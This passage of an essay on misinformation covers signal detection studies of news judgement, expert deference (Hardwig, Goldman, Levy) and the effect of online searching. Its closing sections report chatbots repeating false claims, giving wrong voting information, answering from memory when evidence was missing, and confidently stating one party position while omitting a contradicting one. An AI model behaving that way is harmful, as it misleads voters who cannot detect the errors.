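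Participants also doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news. Pfänder and Altay compared how far ratings of true news fell below the maximum with how far ratings of false news rose above the minimum, and found that the first error was larger (d = 0.32).

Sultan and colleagues did not find that lean. They obtained 256,337 individual answers from 11,561 people in 31 American experiments, reduced each answer to "true" or "false", and applied signal detection theory directly. Participants were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did about as well on true headlines (68.5%) as on false ones (67.2%), so the average participant closely resembles the even-handed reader in the table. Results varied widely between experiments, with some groups leaning towards belief and others towards disbelief.

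Part of the disagreement may come from the answer scales. In Pfänder and Altay's data, participants were less sceptical in studies with yes-or-no answers than in those with a four-point scale. The choice of headlines probably matters more. Three American research papers in their review used headlines collected automatically from news outlets as they appeared, instead of taking false ones from fact-checking websites. Participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false, and they leaned towards believing too much. It seems fairly safe to conclude that most people do better than chance, but much less safe to conclude that they are generally too sceptical.

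### Who judges better

Sultan and colleagues also asked which people judge better, and the table gives their estimates. For age, education, analytical thinking and party fit, the figures compare a case one standard deviation above the average with a case one below. In the last column, a positive number means a greater tendency to accept headlines, which is the opposite of the sign convention for c.

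| Factor | Change in sensitivity | Change in tendency to accept |
|---|---|---|
| More analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Older | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Republican rather than Democrat | −0.42 | +0.12 |
| More formal education | +0.07 (no clear effect) | +0.10 |
| Headline suits the reader's party | +0.10 (no clear effect) | +0.29 |

The cognitive reflection test measured analytical thinking with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who resist such answers were clearly better at judging headlines and a little more suspicious.

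Graduates were no better at telling true news from false than people who had left school early, and were slightly more inclined to believe what they read. This gives some reason to doubt that schools will solve the problem, but the statistical model estimated the effect of education with analytical thinking held constant. If schooling makes people more analytical, some of its benefit would appear in the first row of the table (analytical thinking) rather than the fourth (education). The study also measured years of education rather than what people had learned, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a course in checking sources.

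Older people told true news from false better than younger ones, which is surprising because earlier research found that they share more false news. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who sign up for online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. Recruitment also mattered more generally, as participants from Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk scored 0.60 higher on sensitivity than those from another panel, Lucid. That gap was almost as large as the one for analytical thinking.

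False news in circulation tends to favour Republicans, so a sample of it will contain more stories that Republicans would like to believe. This could make them seem worse than Democrats at telling true news from false. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* repeated the analysis with headlines that favoured the two parties equally, and the gap remained. Sultan and colleagues suggest that the two groups may get their news from different places, in which case the gap partly reflects what people have already read.

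People of both parties were more willing to accept a headline that suited their own side, whether it was true or false, but they told true from false about as well as they did with headlines that did not. Pfänder and Altay found the same pattern. Their participants showed no clear bias about news that suited their party, but were far too sceptical of news that did not. On this evidence, partisans would gain more from being open to news that favours the other side than from doubting news that favours their own.

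Two people with equal sensitivity can still believe opposite falsehoods. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* describes research in which a lean towards statements against Covid-19 vaccines predicted belief in misinformation better than sensitivity did. Analytical thinking may not correct such leanings. Sultan and colleagues found that partisan bias was somewhat stronger among more analytical participants, but they advise caution about this small effect. Familiarity had a stronger effect than any of these. In the six experiments that asked about it, people were much more likely to call a headline true if they thought they had seen it before, whether or not it was true. A rumour that returns every summer, like the one about Taiwan's president, therefore gains credibility from being familiar.

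### The same reader in two settings

The share of a reader's beliefs that are false depends on H and F, which describe the reader, and on the share of the claims they encounter that are false. Suppose the even-handed reader, who accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, encounters 1,000 claims in a setting where 5% are false and another 1,000 in a setting where 50% are false.

| Setting | True claims accepted | True claims rejected | False claims accepted | False share of what the reader accepts |
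|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false | 665 | 285 | 15 | 2% |
| Half false | 350 | 150 | 150 | 30% |
| Half false, with F cut to 15% | 350 | 150 | 75 | 18% |

Although the reader judges equally well in both settings, about 2% of the claims they believe are false in the first and nearly one-third are false in the second. Training that halved the reader's acceptance of false claims, without reducing their acceptance of true ones, would still leave 18% of their beliefs false in the second setting. To reach 2% there, the reader would have to accept fewer than one false claim in sixty, which requires raising d' from 1.05 to about 2.7. The largest difference in d' that Sultan and colleagues found for any trait, between strong and weak analytical thinkers, was only 0.66.

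In the first setting, the reader rejects 285 true claims and accepts 15 false ones, or 19 true claims rejected for each false one accepted. The reader has no bias either way, and the ratio arises because there are 19 times as many true claims as false ones. More suspicion would make things worse for most purposes. If this reader became as suspicious as the one in the earlier table, they would avoid seven or eight false beliefs but reject 190 more true claims. That would be worthwhile only if a false belief did at least 25 times as much damage as a missed truth, as it might when the claim is about which mushrooms are safe to eat.

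All this assumes that H and F stay fixed when the setting changes, and they may not. Orchinik, in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, proposes that a habit of believing what one reads is a reasonable adaptation to places where most information is accurate. If so, people who move to a worse setting should become more suspicious, though perhaps not at once. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines between 17% and 83%. The more false news their 2,735 participants saw, the less they trusted the news. The title of the 2023 version also reported more scepticism in judging headlines, while the published title reports overconfidence. Scepticism would offer some protection in the bad setting, though people would also believe less true news, whereas overconfidence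 would only make them less likely to check.

The example gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Ordinary judgement is good enough where most claims are true, and readers have some control over whether the claims they see are true. Pfänder and Altay suggest that people may protect themselves more by avoiding sources with a bad reputation than by spotting false stories. But readers can only choose reliable sources if someone produces them, and no realistic improvement in readers' judgement would make up for a lack of such sources.

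### Believing more or doubting more

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used similar arithmetic to argue that efforts against misinformation have the wrong priority. They simulated 1,000 readers who see many news items, 5% of which are misinformation. On average, the readers accept 60% of the reliable items and 30% of the misinformation. The population's overall score is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, divided by the total number of items.

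If readers accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, the score, out of 100, is 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5. If they stopped believing any misinformation, it would rise to 57. Raising the acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 61.6% would have the same effect, because each percentage point adds 0.95. The paper's break-even figure of one point is a little low by its own formula. Even if readers began by accepting 90% of misinformation, a rise of less than five points in the acceptance of reliable news would improve the score as much as ending all belief in misinformation.

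Acerbi and colleagues also tested more potent misinformation. In one variant, each piece that readers accepted made them less willing to accept reliable news. In another, misinformation became more common when readers accepted it. Misinformation had to be about a hundred times as powerful as reliable news in these respects before it became prevalent. Even then, readers in the first variant were still more likely to accept a reliable item than a false one.

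The result depends on the estimate that 5% of news items are false, which comes from studies of news consumption in the United States and Europe. If half of all items were false, acceptance of reliable news would have to rise by 30 percentage points to match a campaign that ended all acceptance of false news. The 5% also leaves out group chats, memes and people's own posts, where much of the rumour in Taiwan circulates. Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be low because of existing efforts against misinformation. They argue for keeping those defences and doing more to build trust in reliable news.

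A more basic objection is that the score gives every item the same weight. Doubting a true report about a football transfer counts as much as believing that a vaccine causes infertility. Acerbi and colleagues answer that a reliable item could counter any piece of misinformation, and would then do as much good as the misinformation does harm. That is right about an item that reaches the same reader and deals with the same claim, but most reliable news does neither. They also answer that even alarming misinformation seems to have had little effect on behaviour. If so, equal weights are a tolerable simplification, but the size of that effect is the main point in dispute between them and their critics.

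### What the headline tests leave out

The choice of claims limits what we can conclude from the experiments. Fact-checkers don't rate opinions or predictions, so the experiments don't test them. Pfänder and Altay add that people may recognise false stories partly because fact-checkers have already exposed them. If so, the experiments do not measure unaided judgement, and people might do worse in a country that relied on individual judgement alone.

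The experiments also ask people to judge whether news is true, which probably makes them pay more attention to accuracy than they would when scrolling through a feed. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants with less time were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more trusting or suspicious overall. People outside the laboratory, however, can search online or ask a friend, while most participants had only the headline, sometimes with a picture and the name of the outlet. Sultan and colleagues found that people judged better when the outlet's name was visible, although Pfänder and Altay found no such benefit.

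Almost all the experiments show participants equal numbers of true and false headlines. This makes H and F easier to estimate, but if people adjust to how much of the news around them is false, the estimates describe how they judge news when an unusually large share of it is false. A tendency towards scepticism may be partly a sensible response to that share.

The most serious gap concerns stories that are true but misleading. Jennifer Allen, David Rand and Duncan Watts estimated how much vaccine-sceptical links on Facebook in the United States lowered people's intention to get a Covid-19 vaccine, weighting each link's effect by its number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered the intention by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much (CIDRAP, *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts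 drove COVID vaccine reluctance much more than outright lies did*). The unflagged links were less persuasive per view, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024). One was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died after being vaccinated.

A signal detection test would count belief in that headline as a hit, because the doctor did die. The reader's mistake is to conclude that the vaccine is dangerous, since one death among millions of vaccinated people is little evidence about the risk. Someone could score perfectly on every experiment in the two reviews and still make this mistake. To avoid it, a reader needs to know how many people had the vaccine and how often healthy people of that age die anyway, which the headline doesn't mention.

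### How large is the threat?

Researchers disagree about how much damage misinformation does. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that public debate greatly overstates how much misinformation people see, partly by quoting large numbers without giving the totals. For example, Facebook reported that posts from a Russian troll operation reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Untrustworthy sites accounted for 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around that election, and fake news sites for about 0.1% of their total media consumption, including television. By contrast, Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

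Low exposure also makes it less surprising that the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no measurable effect on attitudes. If 5% of the claims an even-handed reader sees are false, removing 70% of those would reduce the false share of what the reader believes from about 2% to under 1%. A change that small would be hard to detect in a survey, regardless of how misinformation affects people who see a lot of it.

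Some people do see a lot of misinformation. Budak and colleagues report that during the 2016 campaign 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On average, each of these users saw about 400 times as many such links as each of the other 99%. So a national average of 5% might describe a country in which nine people in ten see no misinformation and one in ten sees news that is half false, in which case 30% of what an even-handed reader accepts is false. Budak and colleagues accept that serious harm is most likely among these heavy consumers, and want to hold platforms accountable for their part in it. They also note that harms may be more severe outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is little data.

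According to the same review, most heavy consumers of such material have strong motives to look for it. A defender of self-reliance would say that others should respect their choice, even if it is a bad one. A paternalist would say that these are the people whose inquiry needs interference. Headline tests cannot settle this disagreement, because people make the important decision, where to get their news, before the test begins.

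Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reply that the amount of misinformation is not negligible if the term is defined reasonably broadly, and that misinformation does cause important beliefs and behaviour. The vaccine study supports them on both points. A fall of 2.28 percentage points in people's intentions is too small to notice among friends, but among 100 million users it would mean 2.3 million fewer people who intend to get vaccinated. This figure measures intentions, not vaccinations, and some of those people would have changed their minds.

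Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore the problem, but doubt that misinformation is what makes people act. They think it shapes which mistaken beliefs people hold, such as that vaccines cause autism, while mistrust and polarisation explain why people accept that belief and refuse the vaccine. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the influence can run both ways. Someone who distrusts doctors is more likely to believe a false story about a hospital, and the story then deepens the distrust. A study that compares people with the same level of trust would miss any effect the story has by deepening distrust.

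The mutual account seems more plausible. The vaccine study is hard to reconcile with the view that misleading stories never influence anyone, but the same story affects trusting and mistrustful readers differently. If mistrust accounts for much of the effect, removing one false story will achieve little, because a mistrustful reader will find another.

*Misleading panic over misinformation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites people's low exposure to misinformation to argue for free expression and for giving users more control over what they see. The evidence does not quite support that conclusion. Low exposure could mean that free discussion has worked well, or that good newspapers, fact-checkers and platform rules have kept most false stories away from most people. Cato argues more convincingly that what counts as misleading is largely subjective, because every report leaves something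 out and people disagree about which omissions matter.

Much of the dispute over numbers depends on how broadly misinformation is defined. According to a Pulitzer Center article, Nyhan, who thinks the threat is overstated, told an interviewer that it is not useful to call the *Tribune* story misinformation. Jon Roozenbeek, who sides with Ecker, says in the same article that if the word covers only fabricated news, there is not much of it to see. Under the narrow definition, officials could identify misinformation fairly reliably, but suppressing it would achieve little for the average reader. Under the broad definition, the harm is much greater, but the material includes accurate reporting by an ordinary newspaper, which few people would trust a ministry to remove.

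## Relying on others when checking a claim

Checking a claim usually means trusting one source in order to test another. A reader of the *Tribune* story cannot work out by careful thinking alone how often healthy doctors die without being vaccinated. The reader has to get that figure from a health agency, a newspaper or a friend who follows the subject, and then decide whether to believe it.

### Why it can be reasonable to defer

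The philosopher John Hardwig called this condition "epistemic dependence" in a 1985 paper of that name. People who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have mostly never seen the studies, and could not judge the statistics if they had. It would be odd to conclude that they believe it for no good reason. Hardwig's explanation is that a good reason to think that someone else has the evidence is itself a good reason to believe the claim. His case for deferring goes roughly like this:

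1. A layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has strong evidence for a claim.
2. She cannot collect or assess that evidence herself without becoming an expert.
3. If she tries anyway, she will reach her conclusion from less evidence, which she understands less well.
4. So she often has better reason to accept the expert's conclusion than her own.

Experts also have to rely on others. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, because it took several specialisms and more years of work than one career allows. Either nobody knows the result, or people can know things without having the evidence for them. *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (Simpson and Handfield, 2025) attributes to Hardwig the view that a strict demand for self-reliance defeats itself, since it would make it rational for people to throw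 away most of the evidence they could have used.

Citizens who choose their own experts are still using their own judgement, so relying on others does not refute the self-reliance view. But they need a different skill, the ability to recognise reliable people, often in fields they know nothing about.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Alvin Goldman (2001) considered a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and cannot follow the evidence of either. She has to look for indirect signs of which one to believe. Elizabeth Anderson (2011) proposed a list of such signs, and thought that someone with an ordinary education and an internet connection could apply it to climate science. Neil Levy is much less hopeful in *Bad Beliefs* (2022). He thinks that people know the signs of expertise well, and that frauds imitate those signs for this reason.

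| Sign | Why it should help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | Someone who can answer every objection probably knows the subject | Practised debaters can raise points faster than anyone can answer them |
| Credentials | Universities and journals test competence | Lobbyists and cranks set up bodies and journals that look much the same |
| Track record | Anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse takes place | In most fields only an expert can tell whether a prediction came true |
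| Honesty and lack of bias | People who hide data or profit from a claim deserve less trust | Each side accuses the other, and both can cite real scandals |
| Agreement among experts | Many people are less likely to make the same mistake | Experts may copy one another, or keep dissenters out |

The American College of Pediatricians shows how credentials can mislead. A small number of right-wing doctors founded it to promote their views, and when it condemned gender reassignment surgery, many people thought this was the profession's position. The main professional body, the American Academy of Pediatrics, took a much more positive view. Levy tells the two apart by the size and breadth of their membership. A novice could do the same, but only if she suspected there were two bodies to compare.

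Imitations of trusted sources also damage trust in the real ones. The publisher Elsevier once worked with drug companies to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. The fakes benefited from Elsevier's reputation, and when they were exposed, readers had reason to doubt its real journals.

Some signs are uninformative even when nobody has faked them. The biologist Michael Behe defends "intelligent design", which most scientists regard as creationism presented as science, and his own department posted a notice disowning it. A department would do that if the theory had no good evidence behind it, but also if scientists were uniting against dissenters, so the notice doesn't help a novice tell which is happening.

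Goldman raised a related worry, that agreement among experts adds no evidence if they merely copy one another. Suppose that an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 70% of the time. If a second, equally good expert independently reaches the same answer, the chance that it is correct rises to 84%. If the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first says, the chance stays at 70%, however many such disciples there are. Levy replies that such perfect disciples hardly exist, because even children reject what seems implausible, and even partial independence makes agreement informative. If a follower copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently, that follower's agreement raises the chance to 75%, and ten such followers who all agree raise it to 97%. But this assumes that the followers were free to disagree. If a university gives doctorates only to people who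 accept the standard view, everyone with a doctorate from it will accept that view, whether or not it is true.

### Levy's case against blaming the believer

Levy uses these failures to explain why people reject well-established findings. By "bad beliefs" he means beliefs that conflict with those of the recognised authorities on a subject, and that people hold even though the evidence, or the authorities' opinion, is easy to find. His main example is the denial of climate change. A common explanation is that people who deny it reason badly, and Levy used to think so himself. He now argues as follows:

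1. Most human knowledge is spread across many people and generations, and no individual could have produced it.
2. People therefore acquire it mainly by deferring. They decide whom to trust from cues such as apparent expertise, the number of people who agree, and whether a speaker shares their values.
3. Such cues are genuine evidence, so it is rational to follow them.
4. People who reject climate science follow the same kinds of cues as people who accept it, but the cues direct them to unreliable sources.
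5. So the main cause of bad beliefs is a polluted information environment, and cleaning it up will do more good than training people to reason better.

A cooking method illustrates the first two steps. *What is left of irrationality?* (Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio, 2023) describes how Indigenous American peoples cooked maize with wood ash, ground shells or lime. The alkali released niacin from the maize, which prevented pellagra, a disease that afflicted maize-eaters elsewhere. The cooks did not know this, and one who thought for herself and left out the apparently pointless ash would have put her family at risk. To illustrate the fourth step, Levy imagines a traveller who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

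Pollution need not involve false statements. Levy cites modelling by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which propagandists share only genuine, well-conducted studies, but choose those that by chance support the wrong conclusion. Policymakers who listen to them can grow increasingly confident of a falsehood while the scientists converge on the truth, even if the policymakers also hear from the scientists directly.

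### Whether to read the sceptic's book

Levy saw Rex Fleming's book *The Rise and Fall of the Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change* advertised on the website of the academic publisher Springer. Fleming, who has a doctorate in atmospheric science and has published in reputable journals, argues that carbon dioxide has no effect on global warming. Levy had followed climate science for more than a decade, but he could not understand the summary of Fleming's argument, which concerns how radiation passes through the upper atmosphere. The Wikipedia article on the relevant equation required mathematics he did not know. He estimated that he would need hundreds of hours of study to refute the book himself.

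Levy thinks a lay reader who comes across a book disputing the climate consensus with an argument about radiation should not try to assess that argument alone. The sensible response, he argues, is to shrug and carry on believing the consensus. Most climate scientists do the same, since few of them work on radiation and they trust that they would hear of a serious challenge.

The philosopher Quassim Cassam disagrees. He explains belief in conspiracy theories partly by intellectual vices such as closed-mindedness, and he considers shrugging off a challenge closed-minded. On his view, people who refuse to engage with a challenge lose their right to be confident, and so lose their knowledge. In technical cases, such as theories about the 11 September attacks, he wants people to consult the experts and work out which side is right, but he does not expect everyone to learn engineering. His main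 example is the Holocaust denier David Irving, whose deceptions the historian Richard Evans exposed in a book that anyone can read.

Levy answers that most readers cannot check Evans's claims against the archives either. He suspects that he and Cassam find Evans convincing partly because they already know that historians agree with him. History also takes more expertise than it seems to. The writer Naomi Wolf took the phrase "death recorded" in Victorian court records to mean a man had been executed, when it meant he had been spared. Her Oxford examiners missed the mistake, as did a prominent human rights lawyer who checked her interpretation.

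Part of this dispute depends on how likely a reader is to spot a flaw in an argument. Suppose that a reader is 97% sure that the consensus on climate change is right and that Fleming's book, therefore, contains a flaw. She reads it and finds none. If she would spot such a flaw only one time in ten, her failure means very little, and her confidence should stay at about 97%. If she would spot it nine times in ten, her confidence should fall to 76%, and a second book of the same kind should bring it down to 24%. The danger is that a reader who would rarely spot the flaw believes she usually would. Someone who knows how little her failure to refute the book proves can read it without harm, so she need not follow Levy's advice to avoid it. But Cassam's duty to engage would do her little good, and it could badly mislead someone who overrates her own abilities.

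Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio suggest that a reader can also keep a strange claim at the back of her mind, notice whether other people take it up, and ask someone knowledgeable when the chance arises. They add that intellectual virtues help people defer well, since an arrogant person will take little notice of anyone, while a humble one may listen to people outside her own circle. In *Response to Commentators*, Levy allows that deferring to a well-informed network may be much the same as their kind of research. But he remains dogmatic about climate sceptics, and doubts that differences in virtue explain much about who is right.

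In the same reply, Levy accepts that his position has uncomfortable implications. If everyone follows the cues around them, people with good sources are simply lucky, and where the authorities taught white supremacy, many ordinary people could believe it rationally. On his view, Mary Wollstonecraft was not irrational to reject the expert opinion of her day that women were less intelligent than men, but only because she was in an unusual position to see through it.

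### The need for critics

Like Levy, Simpson and Handfield think that a good information environment does more to improve people's beliefs than lessons in critical thinking. But they reject the third step of his argument, and think that it weakens the case for the fifth.

In one thought experiment, a man belongs to a doomsday cult with a clever, charismatic leader and followers who include teachers and lawyers. When the world fails to end on the appointed day, the leader explains why it will end a year later. An outsider who seems equally credible tells the man that he has joined a cult. Levy's advice to defer to authorities because they are authorities doesn't help him, since the two authorities disagree. Still, it is fairly clear he should conclude that the leader is not a reliable guide, because the leader invents a new story after each failure. He can see this without understanding the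 leader's astronomy.

Deference can also be too narrow. Levy describes nineteenth-century explorers who suffered because they dismissed what indigenous people could have taught them about food. He treats this as a failure to defer. Simpson and Handfield point out that the explorers deferred all the time, for instance about navigation, but only to people like themselves. A climate sceptic who listens only to his favourite podcaster makes the same mistake, and it seems wrong to call his deference rational merely because deference is useful in general.

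Their second objection is that the people who clean up the information environment cannot simply defer to the authorities. These people have to decide which journals are fraudulent and which experts deserve airtime, so their task is to find out who the authorities should be. Levy could answer that most people should defer while a few specialists criticise. Simpson and Handfield reply that this gives up the claim they object to, which is that someone's being an authority is enough to make deferring to them rational.

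Finding the right mixture of trust in others and criticism can be compared to a problem in the design of learning machines, which must balance "exploiting" what they already know against "exploring" for something better. If everyone in a town eats at the same restaurant, a diner who tries a new one helps the others, but if everyone is always trying new places, it makes more sense to ask around. The value of a critic likewise depends on how many critics there already are. Doctors were once so sure that stomach acid caused ulcers that some wanted to fine colleagues who blamed bacteria, and those colleagues turned out to be right.

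The cult is an easy case, however, because anyone can see that the world has not ended, while Fleming's book makes no such prediction. Simpson and Handfield therefore show that uncritical deference can be irrational, but not that laypeople can usually tell when it is. Levy also concedes that a consensus deserves deference only after all the relevant disciplines have tested it for a long time, and that this was not yet true of policy early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Even then, he thought most individuals would do better to defer, although collective knowledge might benefit if some dissented. The capacity view needs something like this division of labour. Its institutions should be reliable enough for busy people to trust, but they will stay reliable only if some citizens are able and free to find fault with them.

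### What happens when people search online

"Do your own research" usually means searching online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments, run in the United States between 2019 and 2021, that tested whether this helps. Each day, the researchers picked the most popular new articles from several groups of news sites, some mainstream and some low-quality, and had professional fact-checkers rate them. Participants judged whether each article was true, with or without being encouraged to search online first.

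The table shows the effect of searching on the share of participants who rated an article true, in percentage points. The last column applies these changes to the even-handed reader described earlier, who accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones and has a sensitivity (d') of 1.05.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles | The reader's d' after searching |
|---|---|---|---|
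| New articles, two separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | 1.11 |
| New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not clear) | 0.92 |
| The same articles, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | 1.01 |
| Covid-19 articles, same people before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not clear) | 0.95 |
| New articles, two groups, Google searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 | 1.27 |

Searching made people believe more false news in all five experiments. It tended to make them believe more true news as well, so its most consistent effect was to make them more likely to call an article true, whether or not it was. Their ability to tell true news from false rose a little in the two experiments that compared separate groups and fell a little in the three that asked the same people twice. In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching,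 while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed their answer to "false".

Whether this does harm depends on what people search for. If the even-handed reader looked up all 1,000 items in a feed that was 5% false, the changes in the first experiment would give them about 68 more true beliefs and only three more false ones. But people are more likely to search when something looks suspicious, which makes the balance worse.

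Aslett and colleagues think the cause is "data voids", topics on which hardly any reliable source has published. Mainstream newspapers seldom cover an invented story, so a search for it finds other sites that repeat it. In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searches about false articles produced at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. The rise in false belief appeared among people who saw unreliable sites. People who saw only highly reliable sites believed the false articles about as often as people who had not searched at all.

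Search terms made a large difference to whether people found unreliable sites. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. None of the searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of the searches for "engineered famine" did. Across all the false articles, 77% of searches that copied the headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to copy the headline. Aslett and colleagues note that the QAnon conspiracy movement urges its followers to "do the research". This advice could help the movement recruit people, since their searches are likely to lead them to unreliable sites.

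The evidence about search results is only correlational, and people who get poor results may differ in other ways from people who get good ones. The fact-checkers also often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a secure verdict, the effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically clear in two of the four experiments they rechecked. They also gave participants little guidance on how to search, so the results are not evidence against courses that teach it properly.

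A smaller experiment, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite effect. Its 104 participants watched false videos about the virus and then searched online, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These participants were sceptical to begin with, and a great deal of reliable material about Covid-19 existed by then. Aslett's fourth experiment also concerned Covid-19, but its articles were only about three days old, so fact-checkers had probably not yet published responses that a search could find.

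### Asking a chatbot

People increasingly ask chatbots such questions instead. About half of American adults use a chatbot, and 42% of those users search for information with it, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In a 2026 poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used, or might use, AI for political information said they would use it to check facts.

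Chatbots can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot that responded to their specific reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that talking to a chatbot increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web for themselves. NPR reporters asked chatbots about false stories from foreign influence campaigns for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), and the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, an expert on checking online sources, told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with a search engine would be "ecstatic".

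Chatbots can also plant false beliefs. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, questions the ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2025 the chatbots repeated the claims in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Based on experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their statements less accurate.

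Several groups tested chatbots' answers to voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. McQue reported that in a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of the answers given in October about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

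Other tests produced higher figures, partly because they counted different things. ISD, a research group that monitors extremism and disinformation, found in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. More than half of those were only incomplete or unclear, and ISD judged that 12% of all answers could seriously mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots harder questions about news and politics, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). An error rate of 14% is high for polling places, though it might be tolerable for gossip about a candidate. The election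 office publishes the correct polling place, and a voter who goes to the wrong one may lose the chance to vote.

Unlike these tests, *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) separates a chatbot's use of its sources from the quality of the sources it finds, because the evidence was supplied to the chatbots. Three models were given short passages on what German and Dutch parties had said about particular policies before the 2025 elections, and were asked where each party stood. Other AI models scored the answers for accuracy, neutrality and suitable caution. In the German test, the average score was 97% when the passage was clear, 86% when it was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when two passages contradicted each other.

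When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually admitted they had no evidence and then often answered from memory anyway. Those answers were right in 93% of cases for Claude and 79% for Qwen, but a voter can't tell which ones are wrong, and a party may have changed its position since the model's training ended. When passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first and didn't mention the other. Parties are sometimes vague or inconsistent on purpose, and a voter would want to know that but can't learn it from a summary that confidently states one position.

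### Self-reliance or deference?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who consulted a chatbot because he didn't have the time or desire to do the research he used to do. "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess," he said. Hardwig's argument suggests that this kind of deference isn't necessarily wrong. The voter chose his source, and people can govern their own beliefs partly by choosing whom to trust.

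Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, think that chatbots nevertheless change something important. A search engine returns a list of documents for the user to judge, whereas a chatbot merges them into one fluent answer, which makes judging optional. That difference is real, but Aslett's participants often judged their search results badly, and some people who pasted a headline into a search engine would probably have done better with a chatbot that debunks three false stories in four. Whether people judge for themselves also depends on how they use the chatbot. They can ask it for the election office's web page and then read that page, as they would with a search engine, or they can ask "Is this true?" and accept the answer without checking further.

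Goldman's tests are hard to apply to a chatbot. It can produce an argument for nearly anything, so good arguments are a weak sign that it is right. Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies train them on much of the same text, which makes them more like Goldman's disciples than like independent experts. Track records are more useful, but each new version needs a new test, and there may not be a single record to examine because answers can vary by user. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers studying how chatbots answer election questions consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, but one of them, Adam Berinsky, warns voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. Mistakes are also harder to catch in a private chat than in a newspaper, where every reader sees the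 same mistake and any of them can complain. The only person who sees a chatbot's wrong answer may be the user, who may not recognize the mistake because she asked about something she did not know.

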